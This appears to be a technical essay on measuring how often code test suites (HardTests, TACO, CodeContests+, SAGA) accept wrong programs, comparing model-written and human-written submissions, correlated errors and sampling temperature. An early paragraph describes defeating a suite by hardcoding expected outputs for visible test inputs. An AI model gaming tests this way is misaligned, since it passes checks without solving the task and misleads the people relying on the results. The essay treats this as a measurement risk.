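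The objection is correct that a varied pool is more useful, provided that researchers report the miss rate for each kind of error as well as the overall rate. Others can then weight those rates by the mix of errors in their own programs, as in the SymPrompt table. This works only if each kind has enough examples and is narrow enough for its miss rate to carry over. It also requires labelling some of the new programs to find their mix, and by then it may be simpler to run the suite on them directly.

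### Three targets for a measurement

In reinforcement learning, the test suite checks programs from a single model. The same is true in *rejection sampling*, where researchers keep a model's accepted programs and train on them. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had not contributed to their pool, and sampled its programs at temperature 1 instead of the pool's 0.7. A pool for measuring the false-positive rate during that training would contain programs Qwen3-4B wrote for the training problems at temperature 1. Even that pool would represent the model only at the time of sampling, because training changes the programs it writes.

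When a benchmark scores programs from many models, one average false-positive rate is not enough, because readers use the scores to compare models, which may make different kinds of errors. Suppose two models each solve 40% of the problems, but slow programs make up 30.0% of the first model's wrong programs and 14.9% of the second's. If the small-input suite accepts 95% of the correct programs from both, their scores are 58.4% and 51.2%. The seven-point gap arises entirely because the suite accepts more of the first model's wrong programs. A benchmark therefore needs a separate rate for each model, including models released after the pool was built.

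A suite's false-positive rate can be much higher on programs written to defeat it, because someone who knows its weak spots can write only programs with the kind of error it misses most. The small-input suite would then accept 90% of them, whatever its average on ordinary programs. Someone who can also see the tests can write a program that stores the expected output for each test input and prints it, which passes every test without solving the problem. Models that are trying to solve the problem may never write such a program, so a pool of their attempts could contain none. A low false-positive rate on that pool therefore puts no upper limit on how often a deliberate attack would succeed, though each false positive in it is still a warning, since an attacker could copy the program.

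## How the choice of source models changes the rate

He and colleagues report results separately for their three source models. On the hardest problems, HardTests' precision was 55.88% for programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 59.68% for the 14B model and 82.37% for GPT-4o. TACO's was 17.83%, 34.07% and 63.31%. Precision was higher for stronger models with both suites, but stronger models also write more correct programs, which raises precision even if a suite catches the same share of the wrong ones. The paper doesn't give the counts needed to work out how the false-positive rate changed.

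### The counts behind the AtCoder percentages

The counts given earlier for the 7B model's hardest AtCoder problems, where official tests labelled every program, are inferred from percentages that are ratios of fairly small whole numbers. Recall is 86.67% for TACO and 93.33% or 100% for the other suites. The smallest number of correct programs that fits all of these is 15, of which TACO accepted 13. TACO's precision is 26%, so it accepted 50 programs in all, 37 of them wrong.

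The same method gives the other counts. They are an inference from the percentages, not published figures.

| AtCoder, hardest level | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 15 | 46 | 300 |
| Wrong programs accepted by CodeContests-style tests | 95 | 111 | 201 |
| Wrong programs accepted by TACO | 37 | 44 | 122 |
| Wrong programs accepted by HardTests | 10 | 19 | 54 |
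| HardTests' precision | 58.3% | 69.8% | 84.5% |

A model's true counts are probably not double the ones given here, although doubling them all would leave its percentages unchanged. The paper gives ten percentages for each model at this level, and every true count behind them would have to be even, which is unlikely.

The three models each wrote ten programs per problem. GPT-4o wrote 285 more correct programs than the 7B model, and therefore 285 fewer wrong ones. Yet HardTests accepted 54 of GPT-4o's wrong programs and only 10 of the 7B model's, so its false-positive rate was at least 5.4 times as high on GPT-4o's programs. The rate was at least 3.3 times as high for TACO and at least 2.1 times as high for the CodeContests-style tests.

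The rates themselves depend on how many programs each model wrote at this level. It was at least 620, because HardTests' small LLMGen inputs alone accepted 612 of GPT-4o's programs and rejected one correct one, and the total must be a multiple of ten. HardTests' false-positive rate would then be:

| Programs per model | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 16.9% |
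| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.2% |

The false-positive rate and the precision rise together. Precision rises because GPT-4o wrote 20 times as many correct programs as the 7B model, which more than offsets the extra false positives. HardTests accepts a larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but someone who looked only at precision would conclude that it is most reliable on that model's programs.

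### Why GPT-4o's wrong programs are harder to catch

GPT-4o's errors must be harder to catch than the 7B model's on the same problems. The gap can't be explained by GPT-4o solving the problems with good tests and failing mostly on those with weak ones. The 7B model got only 15 programs right, so it wrote ten wrong programs for nearly every problem, and GPT-4o couldn't have written more than ten for any of them. If HardTests missed both models' errors equally often on each problem, it would have accepted at most about 25 of GPT-4o's wrong programs, which is the 10 it accepted from the 7B model plus one for each of the 15 programs that the 7B model got right. It accepted 54, though some of these may be repeats of one mistake.

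Results for parts of the HardTests suite suggest how the models' errors differ. The LLMGen inputs alone accepted 129 wrong programs from the 7B model, 178 from the 14B model and 313 from GPT-4o. Adding the RPGen or SPGen inputs, which are often much larger, cut these to 11, 21 and 76. Adding the HackGen inputs, which target particular mistakes, then removed one more program from the 7B model, two from the 14B model and 22 from GPT-4o.

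HackGen made almost no difference on the Qwen models' programs but caught 29% of the GPT-4o programs that had passed all the other tests. A team that tested its suite only on the 7B model's programs might have dropped HackGen as a waste of effort.

Most of the 7B model's wrong programs fail even on small inputs. Those that pass are also easier to catch, since the rest of the suite accepted 8% of them, compared with 11% for the 14B model and 17% for GPT-4o. These percentages don't depend on the unknown total.

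### Does HardTests help most with weak models?

He and colleagues observe that HardTests' advantage in precision grows as the source of the programs becomes less "intelligent". They attribute this to less skilled programmers writing more programs that are correct but slow, which HardTests' larger inputs catch.

The observation holds for these AtCoder programs. HardTests' precision is 32 percentage points above TACO's for the 7B model, 26 for the 14B model and 21 for GPT-4o. But a gap in precision also shrinks when a pool contains more correct programs, even if both suites are exactly as good as before. Suppose each model wrote 1,000 programs, and both suites kept the recall and false-positive rate they had on the 7B model's programs. With GPT-4o's 300 correct programs in the pool, TACO's precision would be about 91% and HardTests' about 97.5%, a gap of less than seven points.

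The ratio of false positives avoids this problem. TACO accepted 3.7 times as many of the 7B model's wrong programs as HardTests did, and about 2.3 times as many from each of the other two models. This agrees with the authors' interpretation, but the 3.7 is based on only ten false positives, so the drop could be due to chance. The drop is clearer for the CodeContests-style tests, where the ratio falls from 9.5 to 3.7.

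HardTests accepted 27 fewer wrong programs than TACO from the 7B model and 68 fewer from GPT-4o, so its absolute advantage was larger with the stronger model. The absolute difference may matter more than the ratio to someone who wants to keep wrong programs out of a training set.

The explanation about slow programs is less convincing. Its evidence is that timeouts made up about twice as large a share of the three models' failures as of human failures, but the study doesn't break this down by model. The counts of recovered programs for each model suggest the opposite. Larger inputs caught 118 of the 7B model's wrong programs that had passed the small ones, and 237 of GPT-4o's. If most of these were slow, GPT-4o wrote about twice as many slow programs as the 7B model, and they made up a larger share of its errors. Most may not have been slow, though, because large inputs also expose other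 faults, such as numeric overflow.

On the easiest AtCoder problems, the ranking of the suites reverses. TACO's precision on GPT-4o's programs was 100%, meaning it accepted no wrong ones, while HardTests's was 99.53%. TACO also had the lower false-positive rate for both Qwen models. But TACO rejected between 22% and 27% of the correct programs, in part because it compares outputs as strings. A suite that rejects programs for reasons unrelated to their correctness will also reject some wrong ones by chance.

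### Ten models are not ten independent sources

The rate varies so much between models that it makes sense to use more of them. This helps less if the models make similar mistakes.

Suppose a team estimates a suite's false-positive rate for models in general by averaging the rates measured on ten models. If every pair of rates has correlation ρ, the average is only as precise as an average over 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.3, ten models are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 3.3. Adding more models cannot raise this number above 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3.

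Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for a test suite's rates, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. But several studies have measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs, which is a similar quantity.

The best-known experiment on whether separately written programs share errors predates language models. Engineers had proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

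Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, while only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of those tests too. Independent failures would give that pair less than one shared failure on average.

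About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, more than one program checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero degrees but not 180. Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but more than one of them failed because of it on only eight tests.

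Some supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. The two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misstated what they did.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which can run tools and correct their own code. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

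The other 21 programs are false positives of the 200-test screening suite, and most of them failed on exactly the same tests. The study reports that 121 of the 210 pairs of programs had identical sets of failures, which is possible only if 16 programs share one set and two others share another.

Ron and colleagues traced the most common mistake to a condition about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the triangle has an obtuse angle, the points also fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side. Programs with this mistake appear to fail 419 in a million tests. A program that fails that rarely has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

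One well-chosen test would remove 16 of the 21 false positives, even though the programs come from several companies' models and are written in three languages. The experiment covers only one specification, so other tasks may produce more or less overlap.

### Which models make the same mistakes

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) looked at many more problems. They used 224 from programming contests, with programs from 12 models in five languages. They dropped programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs.

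If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, chance alone predicts *F*₁*F*₂/*T* shared failures. The researchers' score is the actual number minus this prediction, divided by the standard deviation under chance. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests would share 0.9 failures by chance. If they share all three, the score is 3.0. The average score over all pairs was 2.04, equivalent to about 2.3 shared failures out of three in this example. The average on edge cases was 3.39.

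The chance calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so some of this overlap only shows that certain tests are harder than others. The reason two programs fail on the same inputs matters little for a pool, because a suite that lacks those inputs will accept both.

Changing the model reduced the overlap more than changing the language or the prompt. The overlap score was 0.36 lower on average for two programs from different models than for two from the same model, and 0.78 lower on edge cases. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, so a team can't use a second prompt in place of a second model. The score also varied a lot between pairs of models, with only 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash but 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two weaker models. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures generally overlapped less with those of other models.

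Evidence from outside programming supports the opposite pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

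The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong, far fewer than a program does, and the questions that good models still miss may each have one wrong option that models are especially likely to choose. The results on code are therefore the better guide for a pool of programs. They suggest that adding a tenth weak model adds few new errors, and that a pool of weak models may lack the errors a strong model makes.

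### When the model that wrote the tests also wrote the programs

GPT-4o helped make all of HardTests' inputs and also wrote a third of the programs in the main comparison, which could bias the rate. A model that fails to handle an edge case in its solution may also leave that case out of its tests, and the tests would then accept its own wrong programs more often than those of other models.

HardTests' false positives rise more steeply from the 7B model to GPT-4o than those of the other suites, as we would expect from a shared blind spot. But the CodeContests method creates tests by mutating existing inputs, without a language model, and its tests also accepted twice as many wrong programs from GPT-4o as from the 7B model. So shared blind spots can't fully explain the increase, and they may not contribute to it.

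He and colleagues also had other models write the tests for 500 AtCoder problems. They don't say which model wrote the programs, but it was probably GPT-4o, because most of the figures for GPT-4o's tests exactly match those for GPT-4o's programs in the main comparison. On the hardest problems, the precision and recall imply that Claude 4 Sonnet's tests accepted 0.38 times as many wrong programs as GPT-4o's own tests, Kimi K2's accepted 0.79 times as many, and Qwen3-Coder's accepted 1.6 times as many. Two of the three outside models did better than GPT-4o, but both are newer and may simply write better tests.

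To separate the two explanations, at least two models have to write both tests and programs. Here is an invented example, showing false-positive rates:

| | Model A's wrong programs | Model B's wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by model A | 12% | 6% |
| Tests by model B | 15% | 13% |

Model A writes the better tests. Its suite accepts wrong programs less often than model B's, by three percentage points on model A's programs and seven on model B's. If neither model had particular trouble catching its own errors, these two gaps should be about equal. The four-point difference between them suggests that a model's tests tend to miss the kinds of errors it makes in its own programs. A comparison using only model A's programs would not have shown this.

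Nogueira and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving GPT-5-mini, which wrote their test inputs, out of the 12 models they evaluated. But those 12 included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, which OpenAI also makes. Some of the bias could remain if models from one company tend to share errors, as Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions.

### Leaving one model out

A related problem arises when a team chooses tests using a pool of wrong programs and then measures those tests on the same pool. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, dealt with this problem while building EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. They expanded HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1. Because running that many tests is slow, they also looked for a small subset that would catch nearly as many wrong programs.

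One method keeps just enough tests to reject every wrong program in a pool that the full suite rejects. It chooses tests greedily, adding at each step the one that rejects the most wrong programs the chosen tests still accept. Because the small suite matches the full suite on that pool by design, the match is little evidence of how it will do on programs from a new model, which played no part in the selection.

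To estimate how the small suite would perform on a new model's programs, Liu and colleagues left out one model at a time. They selected tests using only the other models' wrong programs, then measured the loss on the left-out model's programs. If that model makes a mistake that no other model made, the selection may have dropped the only test that exposes it, in which case the small suite will accept the program.

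Leaving out a model's programs during selection doesn't remove that model's influence on the tests themselves. ChatGPT wrote the first inputs, which EvalPlus used to generate the rest, and it was also one of the 26 models evaluated.

The same procedure can check whether a measured rate carries over to another model. With the recovered HardTests counts, and assuming 1,000 programs per model, it gives:

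| Model left out | HardTests' rate on the other two | Rate on the model left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 7.7% |

Predicting GPT-4o's rate from the two Qwen models' results would have given about a fifth of the actual rate. Other totals change the size of the error, but the prediction is always at least 3.8 times too low. The ranking of the suites carries over much better. At this level, HardTests accepted the fewest wrong programs from every model, followed by TACO and then the CodeContests-style tests.

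Leaving out only one Qwen model can make the check too easy, because the other Qwen model stays in the pool. In Kim and colleagues' data, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. When a pool contains closely related models, leaving out the whole family better tests how well the rate will hold for an unfamiliar model.

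## Wrong programs by models compared with wrong programs by people

Contest websites hold millions of wrong programs that people wrote, and the online judge has already labelled them, so a team can measure a test suite without sampling programs from a model. Wang and colleagues did this for CodeContests+, their rebuilt version of CodeContests. Its rates often appear beside those of HardTests, but none of the programs behind them were written by models.

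### CodeContests+ and its 1.72 million submissions

CodeContests includes tens of millions of contest submissions, each marked correct or incorrect. Wang and colleagues drew 1.72 million of them for 10,166 problems, with 10 to 100 correct and 10 to 100 incorrect submissions per problem. Running these on the old and new tests took more than 300 million program executions on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

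The team calculated a true positive rate and a true negative rate for each problem, then counted the problems on which both rates reached a given threshold. CodeContests+ comes in five sizes, from 25 to 98 tests per problem on average, depending on how often each generator command runs. With the largest size, almost twice as many problems reached the threshold as with the original CodeContests tests. The smallest size has a quarter as many tests as the original, but over 80% more problems still reached the threshold.

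The problems on which both rates are at least 0.9 make up the subset CodeContests+HQ. The 0.9 threshold guarantees less for problems with fewer submissions. Suppose a suite would accept 20% of all wrong submissions to some problem. With 100 wrong submissions in the pool, it has only about a 0.6% chance of accepting ten or fewer and so reaching a true negative rate of 0.9 by luck. With ten wrong submissions, it reaches 0.9 if it accepts at most one, which has a 38% chance. The true negative rates in the subset are somewhat too high because the same submissions were used to select the problems and to calculate the rates.

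### How a useless suite gets a high true negative rate

On the more than 4,000 problems mentioned earlier, the original CodeContests tests had a high true negative rate only because they rejected almost every program, right or wrong. A program has to pass every test to be accepted, so a single faulty test can cause almost all programs to be rejected.

The two main causes were invalid inputs and missing special checkers. On an invalid input, such as a graph with a cycle in a topological sorting problem, even a correct program may crash or print something meaningless. Without a special checker, a test can reject a valid answer because it differs from the stored one. If each of ten tests has two valid answers and a correct program is equally likely to print either, its chance of matching all ten stored answers is 1 in 1,024. Wrong programs also fail these tests, but not because the tests detected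 their bugs.

Averaging over problems can hide this. Suppose the tests reject 98% of wrong submissions on 4,000 broken problems and 80% on the other 6,166. The mean true negative rate is 87%, which suggests a false-positive rate of 13%, but the false-positive rate on the problems where the tests work is 20%. The HQ subset removes the broken problems by also requiring a high true positive rate.

### HardTests on human submissions

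He and colleagues also ran their test suites on programs written by people. They randomly chose 800 Codeforces problems from a public collection of 690,000 Python submissions and took ten submissions for each problem. Codeforces had already judged all 8,000 submissions.

The precision ranking of HardTests and TACO largely reverses between model-written and human-written programs. HardTests had higher precision in ten of twelve comparisons on programs from the three models, but TACO had higher precision on human submissions at three of the four difficulty levels. TACO's recall on human submissions was lower than that of HardTests at every level.

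| Difficulty | Precision, TACO | Precision, HardTests | Recall, TACO | Recall, HardTests | Wrong programs accepted, TACO | Wrong programs accepted, HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.28% | 93.29% | 88.89% | 94.13% | 38 | 75 |
| 2 | 91.48% | 85.15% | 81.59% | 95.05% | 66 | 144 |
| 3 | 75.90% | 73.71% | 78.84% | 93.59% | 168 | 224 |
| 4+ | 62.23% | 64.16% | 73.77% | 89.35% | 227 | 253 |

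The last two columns are inferred from the published percentages, in the same way as the AtCoder counts earlier. They fit a pool with 3,154 correct programs. If the four levels cover all 8,000 submissions, the other 4,846 were wrong, and the false-positive rates are 10.3% for TACO, 14.3% for CodeContests and 14.4% for HardTests.

HardTests accepted more wrong human programs than TACO even at the hardest level, 253 compared with 227. Its precision there was still higher because it also accepted more correct programs, 453 compared with 374, which is a proportionally larger increase.

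The paper also gives separate results for the models' programs on Codeforces problems, which allows a closer comparison. This table shows the number of wrong programs HardTests accepted divided by the number TACO accepted, so a figure below 1 favours HardTests.

| Difficulty | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
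| 3 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 4+ | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 1.1 |

Above the easiest level, HardTests compares most favorably with TACO on programs from the two Qwen models, less favorably on GPT-4o's, and least favorably on people's. On human submissions, TACO has the lower false-positive rate at every level, but HardTests is the better choice for filtering programs that any of these models write for hard problems.

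### Other differences between the two pools

The reversal may come from differences between the problems rather than from who wrote the programs. The human submissions are for a different set of problems. The team also chose the models' Codeforces problems from levels 1 to 4, while the human results use "4+", so the hardest group may not be equally hard in both sets.

The languages probably differ as well. The human programs are in Python, while the model-written solutions that the paper prints are in C++. Python's integers can grow to any size, so the human programs can't contain the overflow errors that are common in C++. Python is also slower, which ought to produce more timeouts, yet slow programs made up a smaller share of the human errors than of the model errors.

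Every human submission also had a verdict, whereas the models' Codeforces programs were labelled selectively, as described earlier. This exaggerates the differences between suites in the model columns. It shouldn't change which suite does best, except by chance, because the suites differ only on the disputed problems.

The biggest complication is that TACO's tests reject 558 of the 3,154 correct programs, while HardTests rejects 205. A suite that does this probably also rejects some wrong programs by accident. Suppose these mistaken rejections affect correct and wrong programs equally often. If HardTests had made as many of them as TACO, its false positives would have fallen from 696 to about 592, compared with TACO's 499. Mistaken rejections would then explain about half the gap in false positives between the two suites.

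This correction amounts to comparing precision, the number of wrong programs accepted for each correct program accepted. By that measure, TACO still does better at levels 1 to 3. But its mistaken rejections are probably concentrated on particular problems, such as those that need a special checker. If those problems attract more wrong submissions than others, the correction is too small. A cleaner test would leave out every problem on which either suite rejects most of the correct programs.

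### Do tests written by models miss human errors?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, argue that tests built with language models are biased towards the errors that models make. They report that such tests miss bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. They also compared patterns of error using principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few that can be plotted. The models' errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors were widely scattered.

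This bears directly on the choice of pool, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives the miss rates only in a chart and doesn't describe how the model-written programs were sampled. The gap could simply mean that the models' errors were cruder, in which case tests written by people might show it too. Showing that the tests are responsible would require running both model-written and human-written tests on both kinds of program.

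Two other results in the paper complicate the argument. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, and submitted them to LeetCode's judge, which rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. These are shares of accepted programs, not false-positive rates, but they show that tests made with a language model's help miss many model errors too. They also found that models' solutions easily pass tests that the same models wrote. This fits the idea that a model's solutions and tests share blind spots, which would make its tests worse at catching its own errors.

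Most of a model's wrong programs may be so crude that almost any test rejects them, while the few subtle ones may pass because the model that wrote the tests overlooked the same case.

The HardTests results allow a rough version of the missing comparison, because CodeContests' tests were made by mutation, without a language model. On the hardest Codeforces problems, the CodeContests tests accepted about 2.8 times as many of GPT-4o's wrong programs as HardTests did, but only 1.2 times as many wrong human programs. At level 3, the ratios were 1.9 and 0.9. HardTests' advantage over mutated tests shrinks or disappears on human errors, as Ma and colleagues would predict. TACO doesn't fit this pattern, because a language model also wrote its inputs, yet it accepted the fewest wrong human programs of the three suites. A simpler explanation for the HardTests results is that its large inputs are best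 at catching slow programs, which were rarer among the human submissions.

### What Ma and colleagues measured on human submissions

Most of the paper's numbers come from TCGBench, a pool of wrong programs written by people. It covers 1,840 problems from AtCoder, Codeforces and the Chinese site Nowcoder, with an average of 36.66 wrong submissions per problem. All of these submissions gave a wrong answer or ran out of time. The main comparison uses 270 recent problems with an average of 41.41 wrong submissions each, and every method below uses the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write the tests.

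| Method, with 50 tests per problem | Wrong submissions accepted | Problems on which it rejected every wrong submission |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain (model writes inputs and outputs) | 31.7% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus (mutated inputs) | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 9.4% | 32.6% |

SAGA, the paper's own method, shows the model ten correct human solutions per problem, along with pairs containing a contestant's correct program and the wrong one submitted just before it. The paper doesn't describe keeping the wrong submissions given to the model separate from those used to measure SAGA, so the measured rate of accepting wrong programs could be too low. The effect is probably modest, since a version without the wrong submissions still accepted only 12.0% of wrong programs.

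The last column depends on the size of the pool, because each additional wrong program is another one the tests could miss. It is therefore not comparable with the same measure on a pool of ten model-written programs per problem. If SAGA had a 9.4% chance of missing each wrong submission, independently of the others, it would reject all 41 on fewer than 2% of problems. It rejected all 41 on 32.6% of problems, so its misses are concentrated on certain problems.

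Ma and colleagues also mixed tests from different models. On Codeforces problems, random tests from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B together rejected every wrong submission for 26% of problems, averaged over suites of up to 50 tests, compared with 20% and 17% for each model's tests alone. The two models' tests therefore seem to miss different human errors, which is hard to explain if all models share one bias.

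### The case for human submissions

Wrong programs by people are available in larger numbers. Wang and colleagues' pool is about 46 times as large as the HardTests pool of 37,590 model-written programs, and it needed no labelling. With 100 wrong submissions per problem, one can estimate how often each problem's test suite accepts wrong code and drop the bad suites, which isn't possible with ten programs per problem, some of them correct.

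Human errors may also be harder to catch. Among the wrong human programs at the hardest level that passed HardTests' small LLMGen inputs, 41% also passed the rest of the suite. The corresponding figures for the models' Codeforces programs were about 6% for the 7B model, 16% for the 14B model and 20% for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that contestants can run the example tests and fix their programs before submitting them, while the models' programs went into the pool as first written.

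So a suite that does well on human submissions may also do well on model-written programs, and there is some evidence for this. Ma and colleagues used SAGA to write new tests, called CodeCompass, for 101 AtCoder problems that are also in LiveCodeBench. With 40 tests per problem, CodeCompass accepted 6.6% of wrong human submissions, while LiveCodeBench's tests accepted 21.2%. When models attempted the problems, their average score was 9.56% lower in relative terms with the new tests, and two models swapped places in the ranking. The tests that caught more human errors thus also rejected more model-written programs, although the paper doesn't report how many of those programs were wrong.

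Wang and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence. They used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, once with CodeContests+HQ and once with CodeContests. The CodeContests+HQ version solved 81.2% of LiveCodeBench's medium problems and 34.0% of its hard ones, compared with 78.6% and 32.9% for the CodeContests version. Tests that were accurate on human submissions were therefore also useful for judging a model. But the new tests also accept far more correct programs, so the gain can't be credited to a lower false-positive rate alone.

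Difficulty alone doesn't explain how human errors differ from model errors. Of the TACO and HardTests suites, one is better on wrong programs by models and the other is better on wrong programs by people. If human errors were only harder versions of model errors, the same suite would be better on both pools, so the human submissions must contain a different mix of errors. Variety doesn't solve this, because a varied pool can still have the wrong mix.

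### The case for model-written programs

When a test suite will judge programs from a model, that model's own wrong programs have the right mix of errors because they come from the same source. A team generating programs can also choose the language, the prompt and the number of attempts, which are already fixed in an archive of human programs. The human-written programs used by He and colleagues are in Python because the public collection was in Python.

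A second argument for using model-written programs is that some problems have few or no human submissions. About 13% of the 11,690 usable problems that Wang and colleagues began with did not have both ten correct and ten incorrect submissions. A problem that a company or a language model has just written has no submissions, but one can sample model-written programs for it the same day.

Sampling programs doesn't label them as correct or wrong, though. If a new problem has no official tests or judge, there is no reliable way to tell which sampled programs are wrong, and this removes much of the advantage of sampling. The advantage remains for problems on sites that still judge new submissions but don't release old ones, and for private problems whose owner has a trusted set of tests.

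Another argument for human pools is that model-written programs go out of date. The three models in the HardTests study are from 2024, and a rate measured on their errors may be a poor estimate of a newer model's. In the table of ratios, GPT-4o's ratios are closer to the human ones than either Qwen model's are at levels 2 to 4. If the ratios for stronger models are closer still, old human submissions could be a better substitute for a new model's errors than old programs from a weaker model. Three models and one set of human submissions are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the human programs come from different problems. Sampling and labelling a few hundred programs from the new model would test this directly.

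## Sampling temperature and the number of programs drawn

A model's wrong programs depend on its sampling settings, so a false-positive rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another. The number of programs drawn affects how precise the rate is and how many problems a model appears to have solved with wrong programs.

### A choice between three tokens

Suppose a model is writing a loop that should run while `i < n`, where `i` starts at 0 and goes up by 2 each time. The model gives `<` a probability of 70%, `<=` 22% and `!=` 8%. With `<=`, the loop runs one time too many when `n` is even. With `!=`, the loop works when `n` is even but never stops when `n` is odd, because `i` skips over `n`.

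The table shows how the settings change these probabilities, if the software applies the temperature before top-p, as is usual.

| Token | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | 0.7 with top-p 0.95 | 1 with top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | 99.7% | 80.9% | 70% | 83.9% | 70% |
| `<=` | 0.3% | 15.5% | 22% | 16.1% | 22% |
| `!=` | 0.002% | 3.6% | 8% | 0% | 8% |

At temperature 0.7, `<` and `<=` together reach 96.4%, so top-p discards `!=`. At temperature 1 they reach only 92%, so `!=` stays in.

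A weak test suite in which *n* is always even would reject every program with `<=` and accept every program with `!=`. With top-p at 0.95, its false-positive rate would be zero on a pool sampled at temperature 0.7 and 8/30, or 27%, on a pool sampled at temperature 1.

Top-p also limits the effect of temperature. If the model gave `<` a probability of 99%, top-p would discard the alternatives at both temperature 0.7 and temperature 1. Without top-p, rare errors accumulate over a long program. A 1% chance of an error at each of 100 places at temperature 1 would put at least one error in 63% of programs, compared with 13% at temperature 0.7.

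The same temperature can have different effects on different models. Li and colleagues sampled from AlphaCode at 0.25 and described this as relatively high. They had trained the model with its raw scores divided by 0.2, so 0.25 is roughly equivalent to 1.25 on the usual scale.

### What a higher temperature could do to the rate

A higher temperature usually produces a wider variety of errors. The share of wrong programs that the test suite accepts changes if the balance between crude and subtle errors changes. More variety alone doesn't change it, since the new errors may be as easy to catch as the old ones.

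Suppose a model writes 400 correct and 600 wrong programs at a low temperature. Of the wrong programs, 240 are so crude that any test suite rejects them, and the suite being measured accepts 10% of the other 360. Raising the temperature makes 100 of the correct programs wrong. The suite accepts 95% of correct programs at both temperatures.

| | Correct | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | False-positive rate | Precision |
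|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 400 | 600 | 36 | 6.0% | 91.3% |
| High, and the spoiled programs don't compile | 300 | 700 | 36 | 5.1% | 88.8% |
| High, and the suite accepts 25% of the spoiled programs | 300 | 700 | 61 | 8.7% | 82.4% |

In the middle row, the suite accepts the same wrong programs as before. Its false-positive rate improves because the pool has more crude failures, while its precision gets worse because the pool has fewer correct programs. The bottom row is plausible when the model can solve the problem, because one unlucky token can make an otherwise correct program slightly wrong.

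### What studies have measured

Nobody seems to have published the false-positive rate of one test suite at several temperatures, using a trusted judge to label the programs. The closest evidence comes from *mutation testing*, in which researchers make small changes to a working program and count how many of the changed versions (mutants) its tests reject.

In *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2024), a language model suggests the changes. The researchers ran it on 13 JavaScript packages at four temperatures, using the open model CodeLlama-34B. The totals below add up their results for the packages. The last column leaves out the package q, whose tests accepted 88% of its mutants and which supplied more than half of all accepted mutants.

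| Temperature | Mutants | Accepted by the tests | Share accepted | Share accepted, without q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,712 | 3,155 | 47.0% | 29.1% |
| 0.25 | 6,688 | 3,111 | 46.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.5 | 6,798 | 3,168 | 46.6% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 6,171 | 2,807 | 45.5% | 26.6% |

The tests accepted slightly fewer mutants at temperature 1, but the difference is small and each row is a single run. Temperature affected the variety of mutants far more. Over five runs on one package, the model produced 1,217 distinct mutants at temperature 0 and 4,200 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, 97% of the mutants appeared in all five runs, compared with 0.4% at temperature 1.

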